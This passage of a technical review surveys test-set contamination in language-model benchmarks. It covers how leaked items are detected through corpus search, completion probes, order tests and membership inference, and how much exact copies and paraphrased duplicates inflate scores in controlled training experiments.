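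The full list takes several times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues instead used an FM-index, a structure common in genetics. It stores only every 32nd entry of the list, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which a program can work out the rest. Their indexes are 44% of the size of the text. Building them for all 46 terabytes took one large machine 50 days, and counting a 1,000-character phrase in a 17-terabyte corpus takes about 25 seconds. The index finds only exact strings, so it misses matches that differ even in capitalization.

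### How common leaked items are

Li and colleagues' report gave outsiders an early set of comparable contamination figures. They turned each multiple-choice question and its correct answer into a sentence, searched for it with Bing, and checked whether the pages they found were also in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They counted an item as contaminated if its overlap with a page scored above 0.75 on a measure that tolerates small changes in wording. The share of contaminated items ranged from 1.1% for WinoGrande, whose items people wrote from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The method measures what was available on the web up to October 2023, and any particular model may have trained on less of it.

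The table shows these results alongside those of Xu and colleagues, who searched two training corpora (the Pile and DCLM-baseline) and several recent crawls. All figures are percentages of test items.

| Benchmark | Web search to October 2023 (Li and colleagues) | The Pile, to 2020 (Xu and colleagues) | DCLM-baseline, to 2022 (Xu and colleagues) | Crawl of January 2025 (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
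| C-Eval | 45.8 | – | – | – |
| MMLU | 29.1 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 28.7 | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 12.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | – | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | – | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 |

The two studies' results are roughly the same for MMLU and completely different for HellaSwag. They used different corpora, different matching rules and possibly different parts of the benchmark, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. For reading comprehension, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. The 40.1% rate for SQuAD therefore means that the corpus contained many of the passages, which come from Wikipedia, but it is weak evidence about whether the corpus contained the questions. The rate also rose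 from 2.7% in one 2025 crawl to 33.0% in another, so a low rate in one corpus is poor evidence of a low rate in the next.

Other recent audits give much lower numbers, partly because they count different things. The *K2-Horizon* developers scanned all their training data and found that in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match, at most 0.01% of documents matched. But the share of matching documents can be tiny even when every test question is present. A corpus of a billion documents could contain one copy of each of MMLU's roughly 14,000 test questions with only 0.0014% of its documents matching. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports shares of test items instead, and these were below 0.3% for nine of twelve benchmarks. However, that search covered only samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora, and a sample will miss most items that occur only once or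 twice in the full corpus.

The table includes no review benchmarks. For those, the main public record of contamination is the database in *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024). It had 566 entries, based on evidence that 23 contributors had submitted by June 2024. The abstract gives 91 as the number of contaminated sources, while the body of the paper lists 42 sources (corpora or models) and 91 evaluation datasets.

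The database lists IMDb and Yelp reviews for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a multilingual set of Amazon reviews for the Pile and three other public corpora. It also lists SQuADShifts, which researchers built as a shifted test set for question answering. But any overlap above zero was enough to list a dataset, and contributors chose what to submit. The database therefore shows that parts of well-known shifted test sets have leaked into training data, but not how much of each set leaked.

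### Recall from a closed model

Outsiders cannot search the corpus of a closed model, so they have to look for traces in its behaviour instead.

In guided completion, the researcher gives the model the first part of a test item, often with the name of the dataset, and compares the output with the real second part. A long verbatim match is strong evidence that the model trained on the text, unless the ending was easy to guess, but failure to match is only weak evidence that it did not. Fu and colleagues cite several studies in which models reproduced texts verbatim only after repeated exposure, and more readily when the model was larger or the prompt longer.

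OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an elaborate version of this test. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a problem that developers had fixed in a public Python project. The model receives the problem description and the old code, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, yet the model's reasoning included both the parameter and the approximate software version that introduced it.

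OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about every task. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, tests and original fix, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the model it was questioning, and staff reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

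Given part of a task description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition from the original fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function and reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than an identifier, produced details of the description and the fix, including a new pattern for checking usernames. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had trained on some of the problems and solutions, but did not publish the share of tasks affected.

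The examples show different things. The comment that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced was in the old code, and the fix deleted it, so the model could have learned it from any earlier copy of the project. The fixes are also in later versions of the projects, so a model could have learned them without training on a copy of the benchmark. Where the model learned a fix makes little difference to the score, because the fix is the answer either way, but it matters a lot for tracing how the answer got into the training data. A developer who deleted every file labelled SWE-bench would still have the projects in the training data.

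OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because the same probing had found fewer and milder cases of leakage there. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, a problem unrelated to leakage.

### Order tests

Another method tests whether a model was trained on a whole dataset file. If the order of a benchmark's items is arbitrary, a model that never trained on the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other order. The researcher compares the probability the model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to thousands of random shuffles. If very few shuffles score at least as high, the model was probably trained on the file.

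The method depends on the order being arbitrary. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied it to three sets of questions about medical images and four models, and two of the twelve combinations gave a clear positive result. The researchers traced one to the benchmark itself, which groups its questions by microscope slide. Neighbouring questions are therefore related, so the published order is easier to predict even for a model that never trained on it. The other result held up, as only about one shuffle in 2,000 scored as high as the published order, and two general-purpose models from outside the study's main comparison showed no preference for that order.

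Order tests require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. They also cannot detect test items that entered the training data one at a time from scattered web pages, which is the more likely route for film reviews.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The simplest method scores a text by its average probability per token, assuming that models give higher probabilities to texts they trained on. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, since a text from outside the training data should contain more tokens with very low probability. Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data (50% for guessing).

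Fu and colleagues tested three of the assumptions behind such methods on models with known training data. For each kind of text, they took up to 1,000 documents from the training split and up to 1,000 from a held-out split of the same collection. The methods did little better than guessing on pretraining data. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the average AUC across nine kinds of text ranged from 49.0% on YouTube subtitles to 51.8% on scientific papers. Fine-tuning data was sometimes much easier to detect, with an AUC of up to 99.4% on one medical dataset. *CheckMIABench* (2026) later found that no method was significantly above chance on pretraining data for models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

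When Fu and colleagues took the training texts from one domain and the others from a different domain, the AUC moved far from 50%, in a direction that depended on which domain was easier to predict. The score was measuring how predictable the text was. They suspect that in pretraining, models mostly learn the distribution of the data and do not memorise individual texts. If so, domain exposure would leave a much larger mark on a model than item exposure. But a result near chance is also what one would see if individual texts did leave a mark and the methods could not isolate it. (The question itself is somewhat blurred. As *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes, a text outside the training data may still overlap heavily with texts inside it.)

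An experiment from October 2026 distinguishes between these possibilities. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, with the same data in the same order, but added some documents. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They then compared the resulting model with the released one, which was trained without the insertions.

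Training on a document once has a measurable effect, but one too small and variable to identify the document. Among pairs of new documents in which one was inserted once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, and the average effect was about 2% per token. Without a comparison model, every score stayed within 7 points of chance. Even with the released model for comparison, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other documents caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. Detection improved with repetition. At the same error rate, a threshold caught about 79% of scientific papers inserted eight times, though that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

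Fu and colleagues' suspicion is too strong if it means that training on a single text has no effect, but Banaei and colleagues' experiment supports the view that training on other texts from the same domain has a larger effect. Scientific papers that were never inserted into the training data became more probable by 0.042 on a logarithmic scale, because the model had trained on other scientific papers. Inserting a paper added a further 0.023, so nearly two thirds of an inserted paper's gain came from other papers in its domain. The proportion would differ in other training runs, since this was one small model and 90% of the inserted text was scientific papers.

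It is therefore risky to infer from high probabilities that a model trained on particular test items. Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 scientific papers, none of which they had inserted into the training data, with posts from a question-and-answer site. The papers looked like training data in more than 99.9% of trials. A set of IMDb reviews could produce the same false result merely because the model had trained on other film reviews.

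A fair test would compare the benchmark's reviews with others of the same age, length and style that were certainly absent from the training data. It might not need many reviews, since Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting the effect with 13 pairs of well-matched documents and the ideal comparison model. But IMDb's reviews had been public for years before the current models existed, and similar reviews that no crawler had collected seem hard to find.

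## How much exposure to test items raises a score

If a fifth of a benchmark's items appear in the training data, how far to discount the score depends on how much better the model does on those items than it would have done without exposure to them.

### The arithmetic of a leak

Let c be the share of test items that leaked. If the leaked items are otherwise typical of the benchmark, then

observed accuracy = (1 − c) × clean accuracy + c × accuracy on seen items

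Suppose 20% of the test items leaked into the training data, and the model gets 60% of unseen items and 90% of leaked items right. It then scores 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%, which is six points too high. The inflation is the leaked share times the gain per leaked item, here 20% of 30 points. Perfect memory of every leaked item would add only eight points.

Scoring the leaked and unleaked items separately gives a wrong estimate of the inflation when leakage is related to difficulty. The two may well be related, since widely known facts appear on more web pages and are also easier. Suppose a fifth of the items leaked, and that without exposure the model would have got 80% of them right, against 55% of the rest. Its true accuracy is then 60%. Exposure raises its score on the leaked items to 90%, so the observed score is 62%, two points too high. Anyone who dropped the leaked items would report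 55% and conclude that leakage had added seven points.

If the leaked items are harder than the rest, dropping them overstates the model's true accuracy instead. Suppose that without the leak the model would have answered 40% of the leaked items and 65% of the rest correctly, for the same true accuracy of 60%. If the leak raises its accuracy on those items to 90%, it scores 70% overall. Dropping them lowers the score to 65%, which removes only half of the inflation.

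### Estimates from overlap

Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, made this kind of comparison on 13 benchmarks with seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. Their "estimated performance gain" is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items judged clean (the seven points in the first example above). They compared four definitions of overlap to see how much the choice affects this gain. Three add up all the stretches of an item that match the training corpus, but differ in how they count and whether they allow small mismatches. The fourth counts only the longest matching stretch, so an item doesn't look contaminated merely because it consists of common phrases from unrelated pages.

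Under the longest-stretch measure, 54 combinations of model and benchmark showed a significant gain, compared with 33 to 37 under the other measures. Only the longest-stretch measure showed any gain on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) or MBPP (programming tasks). For the largest Llama model, the estimated gain was 25 points on Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), 18 on HumanEval (programming), and at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA (physical common sense). The Pythia models gained roughly 2 to 8 points where they gained at all. On two other commonsense benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, no model gained measurably, although up to about half of the items overlapped with the training data.

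These estimates are probably less reliable than they look. Singh and colleagues preferred the measure and threshold that gave the clearest gain, reasoning that a good measure picks out the items that helped the model. But a measure that happened to pick out easy items would also show a clear gain. Wei, Li and colleagues later applied the same rule for choosing a threshold to the model's own probabilities, on MMLU tests where they knew the true score (*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, 2026). When 30% of the items had leaked once each, the rule's typical error was 7.4 points, compared with 1.8 for the uncorrected score. The rule did much better when the leaked items had appeared 64 or 256 times.

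### Copies, model size and corpus size

In a controlled experiment, the experimenter randomly chooses which test items go into the training data. Seen and unseen items are then equally hard on average, so any difference in scores between them is due to exposure.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on a corpus that included questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, scattered throughout. They kept 10,000 questions out of it for comparison. Each model in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

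| Parameters | Unseen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

If a fifth of a benchmark had leaked four times, the largest model's score would have risen by about three points (20% of 15.5).

The table combines two opposing effects, because the larger models also had larger corpora. On a fixed corpus of 7 billion tokens, four copies of each test item raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. With the model fixed at 124 million parameters, 12 copies raised the score by 18 points at 40 training tokens per parameter but had no measurable effect at 300. The second result matters today because developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and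 colleagues put Llama 3 70B at more than ten times that ratio.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment at a larger scale, with models of 1 or 8 billion parameters, corpora of 100 or 500 billion tokens, and up to 256 copies of each test item. On the smaller corpus, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. On the larger corpus, the same number of copies generally had a weaker effect. Including some of a benchmark's items in the corpus raised accuracy on the excluded items little or not at all, and accuracy on the excluded WinoGrande items fell. This supports the mixture formula, which assumes that exposure doesn't affect accuracy on unseen items.

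### Long answers, missing halves and arbitrary facts

Leaked test items raise scores most easily on multiple-choice questions, because the model only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. Reproducing a leaked solution is harder because the model has to recall every token. If it picks the memorised next token 99% of the time, it will reproduce a 10-token answer about nine times in ten but a 400-token solution less than one time in fifty.

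Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The models scored near the baseline with ten copies or fewer, but close to the maximum with around 100. That is a large amount of exposure, since one copy is about 1.4 million tokens and 100 copies make up a fifth of the smallest model's training tokens and 2% of the largest's. Accuracy fell to the baseline when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers. Sampling answers with more randomness also cut the scores of heavily exposed models, by a factor of up to 40.

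In the same study, even a single copy of the test items lowered the models' average loss on the reference solutions below what the researchers estimated they could reach with unlimited training on the clean corpus. The leak had clearly changed the models' probabilities, but not enough for them to write out a correct solution. Review benchmarks are closer to multiple choice than to MATH, because a sentiment label is one word long.

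Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, studied translation, where a test item's source sentence and its reference translation can leak separately. They added 1, 10 or 100 copies of test sentences to the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 325 billion tokens. BLEU measured the output's overlap with the reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100. When source and translation leaked together, the smaller model gained up to about 9 points and the larger one up to 30. When only one of them leaked, the gains were small and inconsistent.

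They deliberately left Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba out of the training data. Even after training on 100 copies of the test sentences with translations, the 8-billion-parameter model scored below 2 in these languages. A model apparently needs some grounding in a kind of text before it can benefit from leaked items. However, a new language is an extreme case of an unfamiliar domain, and a new subject in ordinary English would offer much less protection against leaks.

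The same need for both the text and the answer appears, more weakly, in English. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, compared leaks of the input text alone with leaks that also included the prompt and answer. On the reading questions of SQuAD, a 124-million-parameter model scored 9.1 without exposure, 9.8 with the text and 11.5 with the prompt and answer too. The result on SST-2, a sentiment test, is uninformative because the model had not learned the task. It scored 54.9% with the text alone and 51.0% with the prompt and answer too, while always answering "positive" would have scored 55.8% on the set they used.

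*LeakScale* (Singh, September 2026) separates memory from skill by making the answers arbitrary. Singh wrote 2,048 small database and Python tasks, each with four possible values to fill in. A private list determined the right value, which could not be inferred from the task. For each model and kind of task, Singh trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. Each adapter trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so every task had a score with exposure and a score without it. Each answer appeared 32 times in each of two formats.

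Exposure to test items raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, the level of guessing. Some of the gain remained when the tasks were reworded or restructured. General ability could not have helped on these tasks, so the whole gain came from exposure. Its size is harder to generalize, because Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength and the leak came during fine-tuning, with little later training to dilute it.

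Leaks during fine-tuning can raise scores far more. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a mixture of general instructions and MMLU questions. When the mixture included three copies of each leaked question, the model answered 89.2% of those questions correctly, compared with 45.1% for a version fine-tuned without them.

### Forgetting, and what later training brings back

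A leak early in pretraining may have little effect by the end. Bordt and colleagues inserted their questions into an early stretch of a 124-million-parameter model's training and then continued with fresh text. Once the model had trained on five times the compute-optimal number of tokens, the advantage had disappeared even for questions inserted 144 times. They also inserted four benchmarks, four times each, into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. Continuing for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of that gain. The effect was no longer significant on two of the benchmarks, and scores on the other two were still about two points too high.

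Part of the explanation is a routine feature of training called weight decay, which shrinks all the model's weights slightly at every step. If γ_i is the learning rate at step i and λ is the strength of the decay, the fraction of an update at step t that directly survives at step T is

w = (1 − γ_{t+1} λ) × (1 − γ_{t+2} λ) × … × (1 − γ_T λ)

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, half of an update is gone after about 23,000 steps. In the experiments, the models forgot the questions even faster. Bordt and colleagues therefore used the formula to estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These estimates extrapolate from small models, and an early update can still affect a model indirectly by changing what it learns next.

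Forgetting also depends on new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the effect of the leak stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

A more serious limitation is that these experiments mostly insert the leaked test items at a single point in training. When Kocyigit and colleagues concentrated 100 copies early in training, a spike of about 70 BLEU points shrank to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Copies spread evenly through training had a larger final effect than copies concentrated at any one point, including near the end. Bordt and colleagues also found the strongest effect for evenly spread copies. Developers usually shuffle their data, so a test item that appears on many web pages will turn up throughout training. Forgetting therefore protects less against a widely copied question than against a file that entered the corpus once.

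Later training can also restore an advantage that seemed to have disappeared. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of GSM8K and MBPP into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end, the exposed models scored about the same as unexposed ones. After both went through post-training without any test items, the exposed models again scored higher, in most cases by 2 to 4 points. The advantage was confined to the leaked benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning, but a smaller one also appeared on control benchmarks after reinforcement learning.

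By the study's formula, the 95% margin of error on one such gap is nearly four points on a test of GSM8K's size. The evidence is that the pattern repeats across models and tasks, though each setting had only one training run. In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, by contrast, fine-tuning on MATH's training problems made the test solutions less probable if the model had trained on many copies of those solutions, apparently because the fine-tuning overwrote what the model had memorised.

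The experiment closest to a film-review benchmark is also the oldest. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, pretrained BERT on Wikipedia and labelled sentences from SST, then fine-tuned it for sentiment. With 200 copies of the labelled sentences and only 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, the model scored almost 40 points higher on test sentences from its pretraining data than on others. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens, the advantage was less than one point, even though the pretrained model could still reproduce some of the labels. Across their three datasets, the advantage was more typically 2 to 6 points where there was one. Early leaks helped more than late ones, by up to 17 points, whereas later studies found the reverse. The corpora were tiny, and the learning rate fell steadily during training, so late examples changed the weights less.

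### Correcting a score with planted items

Developers who know that some test items leaked, but not which ones, might still be able to correct the score. Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers add a few test items to the training data, with a known number of copies, and keep others out. The planted items show what memorisation looks like in that model.

The method starts from a membership score s_i for each test item i, such as Min-K%. Outcomes on the planted and withheld items determine two constants, a and b, that turn the score into a probability of leakage, m_i = expit(a · s_i + b). The simpler estimate then gives less weight to items that probably leaked. With y_i equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, it is

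weighted estimate = Σ (1 − m_i) y_i / Σ (1 − m_i)

This is a softer version of dropping the leaked items, and it fails in the same way when they are unusually hard or easy. The second estimate replaces doubtful answers instead of discounting them:

combined estimate = (1/n) × Σ [m_i q_i + (1 − m_i) y_i]

Here n is the number of items and q_i is the probability that the model would have answered item i correctly without exposure. Wei, Li and colleagues predicted q_i from the confidence of a different model, Qwen3 8B, adjusted to match results on clean items.

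They tested both on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens. The models come in pairs, one trained with test items inserted and one without, so the true score is known. In each trial, 30% of 500 MMLU questions had leaked. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in points.

| Leaked items | No correction | Weighted | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
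| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The combined estimate works very well when heavy leakage is random. It is still 15 points off when hard questions leaked, and it makes a negligible error large when easy ones leaked. A developer would need to know something about how the leak happened before trusting the correction.

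The weighted estimate needed only about ten planted items, while predicting q_i took several hundred. Leakage probabilities learned from planted Wikipedia passages often worked for benchmarks too, so a developer might not have to use up items from each benchmark. But the tests cover only exact duplicates, and the method requires the developer's cooperation.

In the first row, the average inflation cannot exceed the typical error of 1.8 points. Only 30% of the items leaked, so a single copy raised accuracy on those items by at most about 6 points. The Hubble models were trained on DCLM-baseline, a web corpus in which Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of MMLU's questions. If each of those questions appeared once, the leak would raise a similar model's MMLU score by less than two points. Popular questions may have many more copies, and 16 copies could raise accuracy on leaked items by up to 21 points.

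### What leaked items could explain in shifted benchmarks

A drop in accuracy compares two test sets, and either may have leaked. If the ordinary test has leaked share c_o and gain per leaked item g_o, and the shifted test has c_s and g_s, then

observed drop = true drop − c_s g_s + c_o g_o

Exposure to test items makes a model look more robust only when it raises the score more on the shifted test than on the in-distribution test. If it raises both scores equally, the drop between them stays the same.

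On IMDb, RoBERTa scored 2.5 points above the 90.3% predicted by the line fitted to older models. Leakage could account for this gap if 26% of the test reviews had leaked and the model got all of them right. If leakage raised accuracy on those reviews by only 6 points, the top of Magar and Schwartz's typical range, about 42% would have to have leaked. Neither share is absurd, since IMDb is a public website that prints ratings beside reviews, but nobody has shown that RoBERTa's corpus contained that many of the test reviews.

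RoBERTa's 10-point lead over the best LSTM or convolutional network is much harder to explain by exposure to test items. To gain that much from exposure alone, RoBERTa would have had to recall almost 60% of the test set perfectly. If exposure raised accuracy on leaked reviews by 6 points, it could not produce a 10-point lead even if every review had leaked. BERT also did well on IMDb, and its pretraining corpus is unlikely to have contained any of the test set.

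Leaked items can raise scores more on harder tests. On DynaSent, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.5% and the fine-tuned T5-large 47.4%. If the two were equally good on unseen sentences, gpt-3.5-turbo would have needed to memorise the labels of just over half the test set. That is possible for a public dataset, especially if a copy entered late in training. But DynaSent's labels came from annotators, so ordinary web pages with similar sentences would not have supplied them. The experiments with incomplete leaks suggest that text alone adds little to a score.

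## Paraphrased test items and practice on the same task

The experiments on leaks so far used exact copies of test items. A model could also learn an item's answer from a semantic duplicate, which string matching would probably miss. The effect on scores is harder to determine, because the less a text resembles the test item, the more training on it looks like ordinary learning.

### Reworded test items

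In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword the items of three benchmarks, then fine-tuned open models on the new versions. In one arithmetic problem about ducks, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day", with the same numbers and answer. A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. A programming version of the model rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Even training on Chinese translations of the MMLU items raised the MMLU score to 80.9%. The models were trained heavily on the reworded MMLU items, going through them 16 times.

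A filter that looked for runs of ten matching words detected none of the reworded MMLU items, which was to be expected because the rewording procedure discarded any version that such a filter caught. Comparing embeddings (vectors that represent a text's content) worked better, but no single similarity cut-off suited every subject. With one embedding model, the cut-off that worked for sociology missed nearly all the reworded questions on US history.

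Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to shortlist the most similar training texts, then asked a strong language model whether each was a version of the test item. In CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model, they found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems. In samples of code from three pretraining corpora, the share ranged from 8.5% to 18.9%.

Each model was tested only on items it had seen reworded in training, so the scores don't distinguish memorising particular answers from getting better at that kind of question.

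### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for duplicates on a larger scale and added the missing test. An embedding model turned each passage of Olmo 3's data into a vector u and each benchmark item into a vector v. The researchers ranked the passages by cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when the texts have little in common.

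They searched for items from four benchmarks: MBPP, CodeForces (competition programming), ZebraLogic (logic grid puzzles) and MuSR, whose murder mysteries ask which of two suspects is guilty. For each item in the two programming benchmarks, they took 100 passages from the most similar 0.1% of each of five training sets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each passage was a semantic duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro rechecked those judged to be duplicates.

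| | MBPP test item | Passage in the post-training data |
|---|---|---|
| Task | In a string of 0s and 1s, find the stretch where 0s outnumber 1s by the most, and return the difference | In a list of integers, find the stretch with the largest sum, and return the sum |
| Solution | Add 1 for each 0 and subtract 1 for each 1, restart at zero whenever the total goes negative, and keep the highest total | Add each number to a running total, restart whenever the number alone is larger, and keep the highest total |

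The same few lines of code solve both tasks once you count each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. But the training passage doesn't include this conversion, and noticing it is arguably the hard part of the test item.

Every MBPP problem and 75.9% of the CodeForces problems had at least one duplicate, while no MuSR problem did. The MBPP result is not surprising, since a large collection of code is likely to contain beginner-level problems like these (one asks for the volume of a sphere).

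The CodeForces figure depends heavily on what counts as a duplicate. In 63% of the confirmed CodeForces pairs, the problem statements differed and only the algorithm was the same. Another 10% were ordinary paraphrases, and 15% were near-verbatim restatements. The instructions for the second check also allowed passages that gave significant insight into a major part of the problem, even if they were not enough to solve it. By that standard, a student who learns an algorithm from a textbook and uses it in an exam has studied a duplicate of the exam question, even though this isn't cheating.

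Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and the first judge missed up to 30% of one type of duplicate. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates among pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand. If it made such errors at that rate, independently, on 100 candidates per item, almost every item would have at least one false duplicate. Such errors can't explain the MBPP result, where about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates. CodeForces problems had only a few duplicates each, so the 76% figure depends more on how many errors the second check removed.

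Published filters catch few of these pairs, because nearly all the filters look for shared strings, which most of the pairs lack. The most effective filter, GPT-4's rule, looks for a matching run of 50 characters. It removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. These figures probably understate how well the filters work on raw text, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data and presumably removed the easiest matches.

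Some developers now also check for similar meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines string matching with a near-duplicate search and an assessment of meaning. The check covers 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items, or about five million pairs. Doing the same for a pretraining corpus would take far more computation.

Olmo 3's data also contained exact copies of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set, with solutions, in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. Even with this leak, the model's reported ZebraLogic score rose only 4.5 points during that stage, from 28.4% to 32.9%, and some of that gain may have been real improvement. The developers have since fixed the leak.

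### Fine-tuning on duplicates

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, with worked reasoning generated by Claude Opus 4.5 for it to imitate, and tested it on the original items of both halves. They paired each benchmark with a control benchmark meant to test a related skill.

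The researchers made the duplicates themselves. Each MuSR story is based on a tree of facts about the suspects, so a new story generated from the same tree, or from one with only irrelevant branches changed, has the same solution. For ZebraLogic, they reworded or reordered the clues or replaced the categories. The MBPP duplicates included new Python solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Its semantic duplicates are the most heavily altered stories for MuSR and plain paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

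| | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates: seen half | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Exact duplicates: unseen half | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates: seen half | 87.5 | 39.2 | 55.1 |
| Semantic duplicates: unseen half | 87.9 | 36.2 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| Control benchmark before | 28.3 | 50.1 | 55.3 |
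| Control benchmark after semantic duplicates | 29.8 | 49.3 | 67.0 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact ones and raised accuracy by up to 22 points, even on stories with no duplicate in the training set. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the version that combined all three changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, exact duplicates mainly helped with the half of the problems that had been duplicated, while semantic duplicates also helped with the other half.

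In a further experiment with a lower dose of duplicates, the researchers fine-tuned three base models on either 10,000 ordinary instruction examples or the same set with 500 examples replaced by MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 stories. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates outscored those trained without them on the unseen stories by 11.4 points (Olmo 3), 9.9 points (Qwen3 8B) and 11.4 points (Qwen3.5 9B). About half of Olmo 3's gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

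Spiesberger and colleagues describe this dose as the natural rate of contamination, but they derived it from MBPP. If 40% of the passages in the top 0.1% are duplicates of a given problem, they make up 0.4 × 0.001 of the data, or 4 examples in 10,000. The rate for MuSR was zero. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if duplicates of MuSR's murder mysteries were as common in training data as duplicates of MBPP's beginner programming exercises. The MBPP rate is itself uncertain, because an appendix reports only tens to a hundred duplicates per problem among some 350 million passages. That is a far lower rate, unless the count covers only the passages that the judge read.

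### Was the generalisation shallow?

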